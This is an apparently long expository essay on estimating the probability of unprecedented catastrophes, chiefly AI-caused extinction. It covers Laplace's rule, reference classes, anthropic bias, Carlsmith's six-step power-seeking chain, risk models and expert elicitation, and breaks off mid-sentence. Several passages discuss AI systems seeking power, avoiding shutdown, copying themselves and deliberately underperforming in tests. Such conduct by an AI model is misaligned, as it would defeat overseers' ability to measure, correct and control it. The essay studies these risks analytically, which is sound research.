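The choice of time unit matters less when there is a track record. After 80 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule puts the probability of one in the next 50 years at 38% counting in years and 36% counting in decades. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes removing the remaining difference by treating time as continuous and adding one imaginary event to a record with no events. The probability of an event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, is then *t*/(*T* + *t*). For nuclear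 war that is 50/130, or 38%, whatever the unit. But if *T* is zero, the formula gives 100% for any future period, however short, so it doesn't help with superintelligence.

Someone could avoid the problem by counting the roughly 80 years in which computers have existed, which gives 1/82 again. The rule gives no way to decide whether that is the right thing to count. It also assumes that the chance stays constant, although AI systems become more capable every year.

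### Dividing the outcomes equally

With no record, Laplace's rule gives 50%. This is an example of the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to the possible outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on which outcomes you list. Extinction gets 1/2 if the list is "extinction" and "survival"; 2/3 if it is "extinction by AI", "extinction by something else" and "survival"; and 1/4 if it is "extinction", "collapse", "stagnation" and "prosperity".

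Even after we collect data, the estimate still depends partly on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose we divide each year's possible outcomes into peace, a limited nuclear war and an all-out nuclear war. Laplace's method adds one imaginary year of each. After 80 peaceful years, each type of war gets a probability of 1/83 for next year, so a nuclear war of some type gets 2/83, or 2.4%. That is about twice the answer we get by listing only "nuclear war" and "no nuclear war".

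The *doomsday argument* applies the principle of indifference to our place in history. If we are equally likely to be living at any point in our species' lifetime, there is a 2.5% probability that we are in the last fortieth of it. In that case, the 200,000 years so far are at least 39/40 of the total, which leaves at most about 5,100 years. Other versions place us at random among all the humans who will ever be born. Because population has grown so much, the same share of births now takes far less time, so these versions give an earlier date for the same probability. Beard and colleagues report that such arguments have produced estimates ranging from the 2.5% above to a 20% probability of extinction within a century. They rate the arguments very low for rigour but think they can help people choose a prior.

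### Choosing a reference class

We can base the starting number on how often events that seem similar have happened, instead of assuming that every outcome is equally likely. The cases we choose for comparison are the *reference class*, and the frequency of the event within that class is the *base rate*.

For pandemics, forecasters can start by counting past cases. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the probability that a natural pandemic would kill over a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They counted four relevant pandemics in the past century (Covid-19, HIV/AIDS and two influenza pandemics), which gives 4% a year and 34% per decade. The Spanish flu of 1918 fell just outside the window. After adjusting for factors such as better medicine and public resistance to restrictions, they settled on 22%. They had no such count for AI, and six of them gave probabilities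 from 1% to 40% that AI would kill over a million people within the decade. Beard and colleagues found the same contrast in the literature up to 2020, where every source that estimated the danger from AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

People who look for a base rate for extinction by AI disagree about what AI resembles. One candidate is new technologies. Humans have introduced a great many, often amid warnings of disaster, and none has caused human extinction. If we count 1,000 major inventions, Laplace's rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, for the next one. *Extinction of the human species* helps explain this record by pointing out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, before they learned how to respond. But it also warns that technology has been making more devastating weapons possible, so early inventions may be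 poor guides to later ones. If we count only inventions that could plausibly kill most people, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, there might be two cases, and Laplace's rule gives 1/4.

Another candidate reference class is species that shared the planet with a more capable one. This class is useful because it includes actual extinctions, many of which humans caused unintentionally by taking over land for other purposes. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900. If the species now close to extinction also disappear by 2050, the total will be 1,058, compared with nine at the natural rate.

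The base rate depends heavily on which species we include. The 543 lost species equal about 2% of the 29,400 that the study assessed. If we include only other human species, such as the Neanderthals, all of them are gone. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) says our own lineage probably drove some of them out. The main objection to using this class is that AI developers, at least for now, design their systems, test them and decide whether to release them, while the Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*.

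Sceptics often prefer a third comparison, with past predictions of doom. People have predicted the end of the world for centuries, often with great confidence, and they have always been wrong. A listener who can't judge the technical arguments about AI can still take this record into account. Some failed warnings were scientific. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or destroy the universe, but it has run for years without doing either. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's demand that apocalyptic predictions meet higher standards of evidence than other claims. This record justifies suspicion of anyone who predicts doom, but it is less informative about AI itself, because the failure of a prophecy based on scripture hardly affects an argument based on how companies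 train their models.

Someone who finds more than one reference class relevant can take a weighted average, as with rival accounts of the chance. Suppose they give 90% of the weight to the 1,000 inventions, with a 0.1% probability of extinction, and 10% to the other human species, with a 90% probability. Their overall probability is (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 90%), or about 9%, and almost all of it comes from the second class.

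### Whether survival biases the record

An obvious objection to counting failed predictions of human extinction is that nobody could record a successful one. The same objection applies to any history of human survival, because observers can only find themselves in a history without extinction, however dangerous it was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur, because we can only observe a past that life survived. In its example, a planet has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In any period, there is a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives and a 50% chance of no eruption. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 1/11 of their past periods, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

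Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, accept that the record is biased and look for unbiased evidence. They argue that if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours, before a catastrophe reached them. Our late arrival therefore puts an upper limit on the rate.

#### What 200,000 years of survival can show

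Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of our species to put an upper bound on the annual chance of extinction from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. Their reasoning resembles the rule of three. Humans would have had a 10% probability of lasting 200,000 years if the annual chance were 1 in 87,000, and a probability below one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. So the annual chance is probably lower than 1 in 87,000 and very unlikely to be above 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

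They then tested how much survivorship bias could distort these limits. Suppose a species can study its past only after a lucky step, such as the origin of language, which takes a million years on average, while extinction comes after 1,000 years on average. Most such species die out before taking the step. The few that take it in time do so after only about 1,000 years, so their history is short. Humans have a long history, which counts against a high extinction rate even after allowing for the bias. In this model, the bias never weakens the limits by more than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

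The bias becomes severe if observers always take nearly the same time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, every species able to estimate its own extinction risk would have survived at least that long, whatever the risk had been. The researchers find this implausible because chance affects nearly all biological and cultural change. Advanced tools and art appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing evidently varied a lot. The limits also fit evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and the 18 mass extinctions of the past 541 million years.

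#### The case against correcting for survival

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks the correction is a mistake. Thomas agrees that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but argues that their survival is itself evidence of a low rate. On the planet where eruptions have a 50% chance, life has a 55% chance of surviving each period, so its probability of lasting 100 periods is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. If the chance of an eruption were 1/11, that probability would be about 1 in 5,000. The fact that life has lasted 100 periods would therefore be strong evidence for the lower rate.

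The two effects cancel exactly. If eruptions have a chance *p* in each period, the probability of a particular history with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>.

The last factor, the probability that life survived those *k* eruptions, is the same for every value of *p*. It therefore can't make one value more credible than another, and the observed frequency remains the best guide to the true rate. Thomas adds that a Martian studying Earth's history from a safe distance would reach this conclusion, and that people on Earth have the same evidence.

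The post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Someone picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If they must play again, they should keep the same gun, but a person who treats survival as uninformative would see no reason to keep it. Players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for those who switch.

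Survivorship biases a record when researchers would have found survivors whatever the risk. Thomas gives the example of someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher picked people who had already reached 100. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young and all had reached 100, it would be good evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* gets a bias in the case of human extinction only by making two assumptions. The first is that there are many inhabited planets, so that somebody survives somewhere. The second is that we should think of ourselves as a random draw from observers at the same stage of their planet's history, which is hard to justify because it isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean for another form of life.

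If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can use their original limits, and even if they are right instead, most of their models change those limits only slightly. Either way, a natural extinction rate below 1 in 14,000 a year means a natural risk below about 0.7% per century, so anyone who puts the chance of human extinction within a century at several per cent must think the danger comes mainly from people.

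We can't use humanity's 200,000 years of survival to put an upper limit on the probability of that danger, because our ancestors faced neither nuclear weapons nor AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how much higher such risks could be than natural ones with President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war. Even if only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, over four times the highest natural rate compatible with our survival so far.

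### Extrapolating from smaller events

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from related events that have. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) estimated the probability that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. They used a forecasting model fitted to past elections, whereas earlier researchers had mostly relied on theory, for instance by treating voters as if they flipped coins.

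The calculation is easiest to follow for a national popular vote. For the 1992 election, the model predicted a Democratic share of 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. About 92 million people were expected to vote. The forecast gives the total probability of results close to 50%, and dividing it evenly among the possible vote counts in that range gives about 1 in 13 million for an exact tie. For the Electoral College, the researchers multiplied the probability that a voter's state is tied by the probability that a tied state decides the election, and got about 1 in 10 million for a typical state.

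Elections to the US House of Representatives provide much more data for checking the method. Of the 20,597 held between 1900 and 1992, candidates won 585 by fewer than 1,000 votes, 293 by fewer than 500, 49 by fewer than 100 and six by fewer than 10. These counts are roughly proportional to the margin, at a little over half an election per vote. Extending the pattern to a single vote gives a probability of about 0.5/20,597, or 1 in 41,000, that one vote decides a House election.

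This works because a tie lies among results that happen all the time, so the only assumption needed is that the probability changes smoothly from one vote count to the next. In landslide years, however, a tie lies far out in the tail of the forecast, and the answer depends on the model's errors following a normal distribution even there. The researchers trusted their finding that a decisive vote was much less likely in those years, but not the exact figures.

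Human extinction is harder to estimate than a tied election in a landslide year, because it would be worse than any disaster on record. The usual approach is to assume that the sizes of disasters follow a mathematical curve, fit the curve to smaller disasters and extend it to extinction. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers have used power laws for biological attacks and solar flares, and an exponential curve for influenza deaths.

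The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Suppose disasters that kill at least 1 million people occur once every 10 years, and disasters that kill at least 10 million occur once every 100 years. A power law and an exponential curve can both fit these two points perfectly. Under the power law, every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer, so one that kills at least 8 billion occurs about once in 80,000 years. Under the exponential curve, every additional 9 million deaths make a disaster ten times rarer, so one that kills at least 100 million occurs once in a trillion years, and one that kills at least 8 billion effectively never happens.

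Real records also allow different starting numbers. The largest solar storm of the past two centuries, the Carrington event, struck in 1859. Samotsvety compares several estimates of the probability of another storm of that size.

| Method | Probability per decade |
|---|---|
| Fitting a curve to recent, smaller storms | 0.7% |
| Assuming that a gap of 165 years is as likely as not to last another 165 | 4.1% |
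| Using reconstructions of older storms | 6.4% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1859 | 11.3% |

The lowest estimate, 0.7%, comes from the researcher David Roodman, whose 95% range runs from about zero to 12%. If 0.7% were correct, the probability of seeing even one such storm in the past 165 years would have been only 11%. The highest estimate counts the 1859 storm as an event in the record, even though the record starts in 1859 because of that storm. Leaving the storm out lowers the estimate to about 6%.

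### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

AI developers face a small version of this problem. They can test a model on thousands of requests before release, but users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict failures that never appear in the tests.

Their method uses the variation in a model's answers to the same request. A model might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas almost every time but give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test request and how it rises among the worst ones. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces a harmful answer with a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The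 method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst request in 100,000 would therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this type, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the ten worst. They also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions, and were off by 5 percentage points on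 average.

All of this depends on the assumption that the pattern among the ten worst test requests continues among much rarer ones. The researchers checked this for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives. They also assumed that the test requests resemble real ones, which would stop being true if an attacker studied the model and changed tactics.

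A developer can measure a model's one-in-a-million tendency to give out a recipe by asking it repeatedly, but no test directly measures a small probability of human extinction. The method could forecast how often a model will try to copy itself to another computer, for example, but someone would still have to estimate how often such an attempt would end in catastrophe.

### Using near misses

Near misses are most informative when we know how many to expect for each disaster. Beard and colleagues describe asteroids of a size that has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. A century of records would probably contain no impact, so we would estimate zero risk from a simple count. Astronomers could do better by counting asteroids that pass nearby. A circle with ten times Earth's radius has 100 times the area, so if we ignore gravity, about 100 asteroids should pass through it for every one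 that hits. Forty passes in a century would imply 0.4 impacts per century, or the correct rate of 0.4% a year.

The ratio of 100 to 1 in this case comes from geometry. There is no comparable way to work out the ratio for nuclear crises, or for incidents such as the Hugging Face hack. One person may think that 1 in 100 incidents like that would lead to a catastrophe if they kept happening, and another may think 1 in 100 million. They could both learn how common the incidents are by counting more of them, but not which ratio is right.

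## Breaking the estimate into steps

An analyst who doesn't know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe can still list the steps that would lead from one to the other. After an incident like the Hugging Face hack, an AI system would have to stay out of its developers' control, gain enough resources to threaten everyone, and survive people's attempts to stop it. Each step may be easier to judge than the whole, and combining their probabilities gives an estimate for the catastrophe. That estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more if the analyst misjudges how the steps are connected or leaves some out.

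### Trees and chains

Engineers have long estimated the risk of rare accidents this way. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main cooling and its backup cooling both fail in the same year. The main system has a 1% chance of failing. The backup fails if either its pump (2%) or its generator (3%) breaks, so its chance of working is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06%, and its chance of failing is 4.94%. The chance that both fail is 1% × 4.94%, which is about 0.05%, or once in 2,000 years.

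An *event tree* works forwards from an initial event, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Each path through the tree is a chain of conditional probabilities. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The first large-scale use of both types of tree was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of US nuclear power plants, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

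Researchers have also used chains for catastrophes that have never happened. Beard and colleagues mention an estimate of the probability of nuclear war that multiplies the probabilities of four events leading from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to war. They also found two estimates of the risk that experiments on influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combines a laboratory infection with a failure of biosecurity, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. In a two-step chain, a 3,000-fold disagreement about each step is enough to produce a gap of about that size.

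### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
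|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, makes plans, and understands the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
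| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Setting out the steps lets readers change one number and keep the rest. Someone who is sure that the AI in the first step will arrive before 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Someone who changes only the third step, to 4%, gets a total of 0.5%. The two can then discuss how hard it is to build safe systems instead of just comparing totals.

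In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the steps. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. He had already called the numbers unstable, reporting that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

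### Steps that move together

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and an analyst thinks each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. Each step then has an average probability of 50%, and if the two steps are unrelated, the probability of both is 50% × 50%, or 25%. But one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, might make both probabilities low or both high. The probability of both steps is then 1% if they are low and 81% if they are high, which averages 41%.

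Multiplication still works in the second case, as long as the second number is the probability of the second step *given that the first has happened*. The first step is nine times as likely in the dangerous world, so once it has happened, the analyst should be 90% sure of being in the dangerous world. The second step then has a probability of (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 10%), or 82%, and the probability of both steps is 50% × 82%, or 41%. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives only 25%, because it ignores the evidence the first step provides about which world the analyst is in.

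This mistake gets worse as steps are added. With six steps of the same type, the estimate is 1.6% if they are unrelated and 27% if they move together.

Carlsmith tried to avoid the mistake by making each figure conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thinks damage of over $1 trillion becomes much more likely once people have strong incentives to build AI systems and dangerous ones are easier to make than safe ones. But he warns that people may treat the steps as less connected than they are, because it is hard to imagine fully what we would believe if the earlier steps had come true.

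One step can also be less likely when another is more likely. If one has a probability of 90% exactly when the other has 10%, the probability of both falls to 9%. Carlsmith suggests that a frightening enough failure could lead to a worldwide ban on some AI systems, which would make the next step less likely.

Fault trees have the same weakness. In the reactor example, a 0.1% annual chance of an earthquake that destroys both cooling systems would triple the risk of overheating, from 0.05% to 0.15%. Beard and colleagues recommend *Bayesian networks*, diagrams with arrows from each event to the events it affects, because they handle shared causes much better. But these networks can require many probabilities. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 1,024 combinations, and for an unprecedented catastrophe most of these would be guesses.

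### Missing routes and cautious numbers

A chain gives the probability of one route to a catastrophe, so it underestimates the total probability if there are others. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound for this reason. A developer might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step, or a system too limited to meet the definition in the first step might still seek power. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. If there were five independent routes with a probability of 5% each, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%.

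The total can also be too low because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Suppose six steps should each get 95%, for a total of 74%. Someone who never goes above 80% gets 26%, and adding four more steps at 80% lowers the total to 11%. Splitting an 80% step into two equally likely parts can also lower the total, because each part should get about 89%, but a cautious person may give both 80% and end up with 64%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

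As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. He also reworded the steps so that they described things going well. He doubts that either check removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

Using fewer steps can cause a different error. Someone who directly gives "AI takes over the world" a probability of 30% may not have noticed how many separate things must go wrong first. One way to test for both errors is to estimate the total directly, estimate it again from the steps, and find which figures explain any difference.

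### Whether uncertainty makes low risk more likely

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates argues that uncertainty about the steps can also be a reason for optimism. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities for a chain based on Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline, and combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts. Because a single low probability is enough to make a forecast low, more than half of the forecasts were below 3%. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

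If a catastrophe requires all of six unrelated steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, there are 64 equally likely combinations. In 57 of these, at least two steps are at 10% and the risk is below 1%. The median risk across all 64 is 0.07%. If each combination is a possible world, we very probably live in one where the risk is below 1%.

The average risk across the 64 worlds is nevertheless 1.6%, the same as if every step were known to have a probability of 50%. More than half of that average comes from the one world where all six steps have a probability of 90% and the risk is 53%. Howard showed that a person's credence should equal this average, not the median. Uncertainty about unrelated steps therefore doesn't reduce the credence, and if the steps' probabilities are all high or all low together, uncertainty raises the credence to 27%.

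Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, found by multiplying the n forecasts' odds together and taking the nth root. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is about 9.7%. For someone split evenly between a 0.01% and a 20% chance of catastrophe, the geometric mean gives 0.5%. They would then accept half a penny for a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, although the ticket is worth about 10p. Some forecasters have good reasons for using this mean to combine different people's estimates, but averaging over the worlds one person considers possible is a separate task. The two are hard to separate in Bates's data because the spread comes from disagreement among respondents.

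Bates also argues that no single number can show which world we are in, and this is true despite the objection. In the survey, nearly all of the difference between the 14 self-described experts and the other respondents came from one step, whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that had acquired serious resources. The experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two. Evidence about that step could move people's estimates far above or below the average.

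### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

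Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be 99.9%.

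A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors must be more common than that. Another study checked the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors in about 11% of them, mostly from rounding and copying.

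Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. The theory might be Newton's laws, the model an asteroid's path, and the calculations the computer program that predicts where it goes. If we trust the theory at 99.9%, the model at 99% and the calculations at 99.9%, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. If the risk of catastrophe when the argument is unsound is again one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe becomes about 1 in 83,000.

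A second, independent argument can bring the figure back down. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, which lowers the total to about 2 in a billion. But if both arguments depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the total is about 1 in 10 million.

Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters mainly for very small estimates, because a flaw of this type might only change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when a flaw is unlikely, but Carlsmith's chain could easily be misleading, and then the correction can noticeably raise or lower the estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chain is a bad guide. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall estimate falls from 5% to 4.2%. If it would be 30%, the estimate doubles to 10%. Someone has to choose the 1% or the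 30% without using the chain, so they again face the problem of finding a starting number.

### Models of specific harms

Since 2025, researchers have tried to base more of the steps on data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to specific harms. The researchers have tested the method in depth on cyberattacks. Each model describes one type of attacker using one type of attack on one type of target. From the 560 possible combinations, they choose a few plausible ones in which AI could make a difference.

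For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Take 100 criminal groups that each make 10 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the numbers to 120 groups, 15 attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, the loss more than triples to $65 million, although no single factor has grown by more than half. (These figures are invented.)

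The researchers first fill in the model for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI. They use historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and ask specialists to check the results. In one test of these checks, they gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

They then estimate the effect of AI from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware with the help of an AI model if a given task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess and a range each time, and revise their answers after discussion under a procedure called the IDEA protocol. When a new AI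 model comes out, its benchmark score shows which of those answers to use.

One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates for two benchmarks that measure similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts are therefore consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

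To combine the answers, a computer picks a value for each quantity from an expert's range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how uncertain it is. It takes all the values in each round from the same expert, so that one expert's pessimism about every step isn't mixed with another's optimism.

The models don't link the number of attackers to the success rate, though more criminals would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often. Fault trees can include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack.

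### What remains unsolved

Most quantitative models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, say "is rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it, so the probabilities of both steps rise together. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be connected and ten inputs have 45, so estimating every connection may add more uncertainty than it removes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies.

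The inputs can share an error too. If an AI model deliberately performs badly in tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full abilities, every figure based on its benchmark scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other input if they included it.

The workshop report lists several other problems. Models of selected scenarios leave out the rest, so their totals may only be lower bounds. Most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although both sides adapt within hours during an attack and change their methods from month to month. There is also no agreed way to validate a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The report recommends building several models with different assumptions. Even if their estimates of the total damage differ, the same safety measure may reduce the damage most in all of them.

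### Why the models don't yet reach extinction

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover loss of control over AI, but they acknowledge that this risk has no baseline. For cybercrime, analysts can start from the record of attacks made before criminals had AI to help them, whereas loss of control over AI could not have happened before AI existed. Cybersecurity researchers also have a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control.

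A model that doesn't cover all the possible routes to extinction can put a lower limit on the risk, but it can't show that the risk is small. If the modelled routes add up to 0.1%, the true risk could still be 50%. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they designed its parts. Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers have no comparable blueprint, because a system's internal workings come from training.

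Carlsmith's central worry is that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would, unlike a reactor, actively work around people's attempts to stop it. Blocking one route to catastrophe could then make another more likely, and an analyst who treated the routes as separate would overestimate how much the block had improved safety.

The later steps are the hardest to measure. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far from humanity losing all its power. He gives the step from one to the other a 40% probability, and there is no observed frequency to check it against. As with near misses, better data on smaller disasters would not show how often they lead to extinction.

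## Running an expert panel and combining its answers

An analyst who has no data on a step towards catastrophe has to ask experts for its probability. Doing this by a set procedure is called *expert elicitation*. The organisers choose and brief a panel, whose members give estimates privately, discuss them, and then revise them privately. The organisers then combine, or *pool*, the answers into one figure. Most elicitation methods are for quantities, such as sea level in 2100, but analysts can adapt them to yes-or-no questions, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*.

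Some topics may have no suitable experts. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, advises settling this before recruiting anyone, because people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. Granger Morgan is an engineer who has run many expert elicitations on climate and energy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on the paper, he says he trusts experts most on questions that depend on natural science and well-tested models, and less as the outcome depends more on how people and societies behave. An AI catastrophe depends on both. A machine-learning researcher may be able to predict how a training method will affect a system's behaviour, but not whether governments will react in time. Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and thinks it is most useful when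 a decision can't wait for the research to finish.

### Choosing and briefing the panel

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that studies have found no correlation between people's credentials, or their colleagues' recommendations, and the quality of their judgements about uncertain facts. They advise recruiting a panel whose members differ in specialism, experience, age and gender. An average becomes fairly stable with 5 to 12 panellists, because one outlier can dominate a smaller panel. Adding members beyond that makes little difference.

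Morgan looks for panelists from every major school of thought, rather than trying to make the panel representative of its profession as a pollster would. This breadth matters for AI risk because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing one, so a panel of only AI safety researchers would probably give high estimates.

The briefing explains the question and the procedure, often with practice questions, but it can also bias the answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on his training courses for the probabilities that more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims lived in England and Wales. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A briefing on AI that quotes Hubinger's ">10%" could anchor the experts in the same way, although most specialists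 will have heard such figures already.

### Private estimates, discussion and revision

The research institute RAND developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to draw on a group's judgment while avoiding the problems of a meeting. Each panellist independently sends in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and the panellists revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Because nobody knows who wrote what, junior panellists have less reason to defer to senior ones, and a forceful speaker can't dominate. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

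Delphi panellists can't question one another directly, so a misunderstanding may survive every round. The IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues used for their cyberattack models, adds a discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe each step. For a one-off event, panellists privately answer three questions:

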